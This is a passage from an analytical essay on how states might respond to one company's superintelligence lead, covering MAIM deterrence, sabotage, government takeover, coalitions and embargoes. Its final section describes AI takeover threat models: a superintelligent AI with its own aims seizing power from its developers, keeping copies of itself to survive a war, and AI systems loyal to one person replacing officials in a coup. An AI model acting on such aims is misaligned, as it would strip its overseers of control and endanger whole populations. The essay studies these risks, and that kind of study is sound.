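In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a non-nuclear form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw that the rival was close to superintelligence, using cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

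*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which summarises the proposal, accepts that a monopoly on power would probably require a way around nuclear deterrence and calls that "a high bar". But a state that depends on its nuclear weapons must act before it knows whether a superintelligent AI could overcome that deterrence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that states also have reason to act early because a leader far enough ahead could interfere with its rivals' AI development.

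Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on detecting a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. A secret architecture makes this much harder. The company in the example has bought no new chips and built no new data centres, so satellite images would show nothing unusual. A rival would need a spy or a hacker inside the company, and would have six months to recognise the importance of what that person found.

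Even a rival that finds out in time may gain little from sabotage. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only before the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI. A cyberattack can take effect within days if the attacker already has access, but the leader can restore its models from backups. If each successful attack delays the leader by two months, a follower that is six months behind needs three to catch up, and the leader will improve its security after the first. Missiles would destroy chips, which take far longer to replace, but they could start a war between nuclear powers.

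Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that covert sabotage is hard to trace, so the threat of punishment may not prevent it. He adds that leaders act on what they believe. A state might attack a rival's AI project because it feared a first strike that was in fact impossible. Sabotage can happen within months, but it may not stop the leader.

#### The leader's own government

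A company's own government can act fastest, because the data centres and most of the staff are on its territory. It could order the company to stop, put officials inside it or take it over within days. Davidson expects a government would have very strong reasons to intervene once a company began to build industry it could convert into military power. He also expects the company to resist by lobbying, fighting in court and making the government depend on its services.

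Government intervention would probably stop the company, but not its country, from ruling the world. The government might keep the AI and use it, with an army and a tax system that the company lacked. Foreign rivals would then face a more dangerous opponent than the company. A takeover by a small group inside the government could be even worse. Fearon's chapter cites research by Davidson and others on coups in which AI systems loyal to one person do the work of officials and soldiers. Officials and soldiers have stopped coups before by refusing to take part, but these systems wouldn't refuse.

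Being able to act quickly also doesn't help a government that doesn't know about the architecture. Officials might learn of the lead only when the developer releases its first product that far outperforms its competitors', or when a rival complains.

#### A coalition of followers

Followers could pool their chips and research. Kokotajlo's guess that ten times the computing power makes research about three times faster implies that three equal followers would together work about 1.7 times as fast as one. If the leader worked steadily at the pace of a single follower, the coalition would need nearly nine months to close a six-month gap. It would need longer if the leader's AI was already better at research, and agreeing on who shared what would take more time. So a coalition formed after the lead appeared would probably not catch up within six months, though it might keep the gap from growing.

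Governments can announce an embargo in a week, and it could deny the leader machines and materials just when the leader needed to build. But a leader that was still improving its software on chips it already owned would be little affected at first. An embargo is therefore more useful against the economic route to dominance than against a cyberattack.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose a different kind of coalition, a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. The members would need to agree on technical standards and ways to check compliance, which would be hard to do in a few months while the leader's advantage was growing. The leader would also have little reason to join, because the cartel would benefit only its rivals. Pimpale doubts the leader would sign a one-sided arms-control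 treaty for the same reason.

#### Losing control of the AI

Finally, the leader might not control what it has built. IAPS notes that a superintelligent AI with aims of its own could take power from its developers, and their lead over rivals would then not help them. Such a takeover could happen within months, and a fast takeoff makes it more likely because the follower gets closer with every week the leader spends checking a new system.

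Loss of control also weakens the case for relying on nuclear deterrence. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observed that an AI could keep copies of itself in many places and restore them after a war, and might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if its enemies lost everything. Threats against cities deter governments that want to keep them, but might not deter such a system. It would still need electricity and working chips, though, so it would have something to lose in a nuclear war until robots could rebuild power stations and chip factories without human help.
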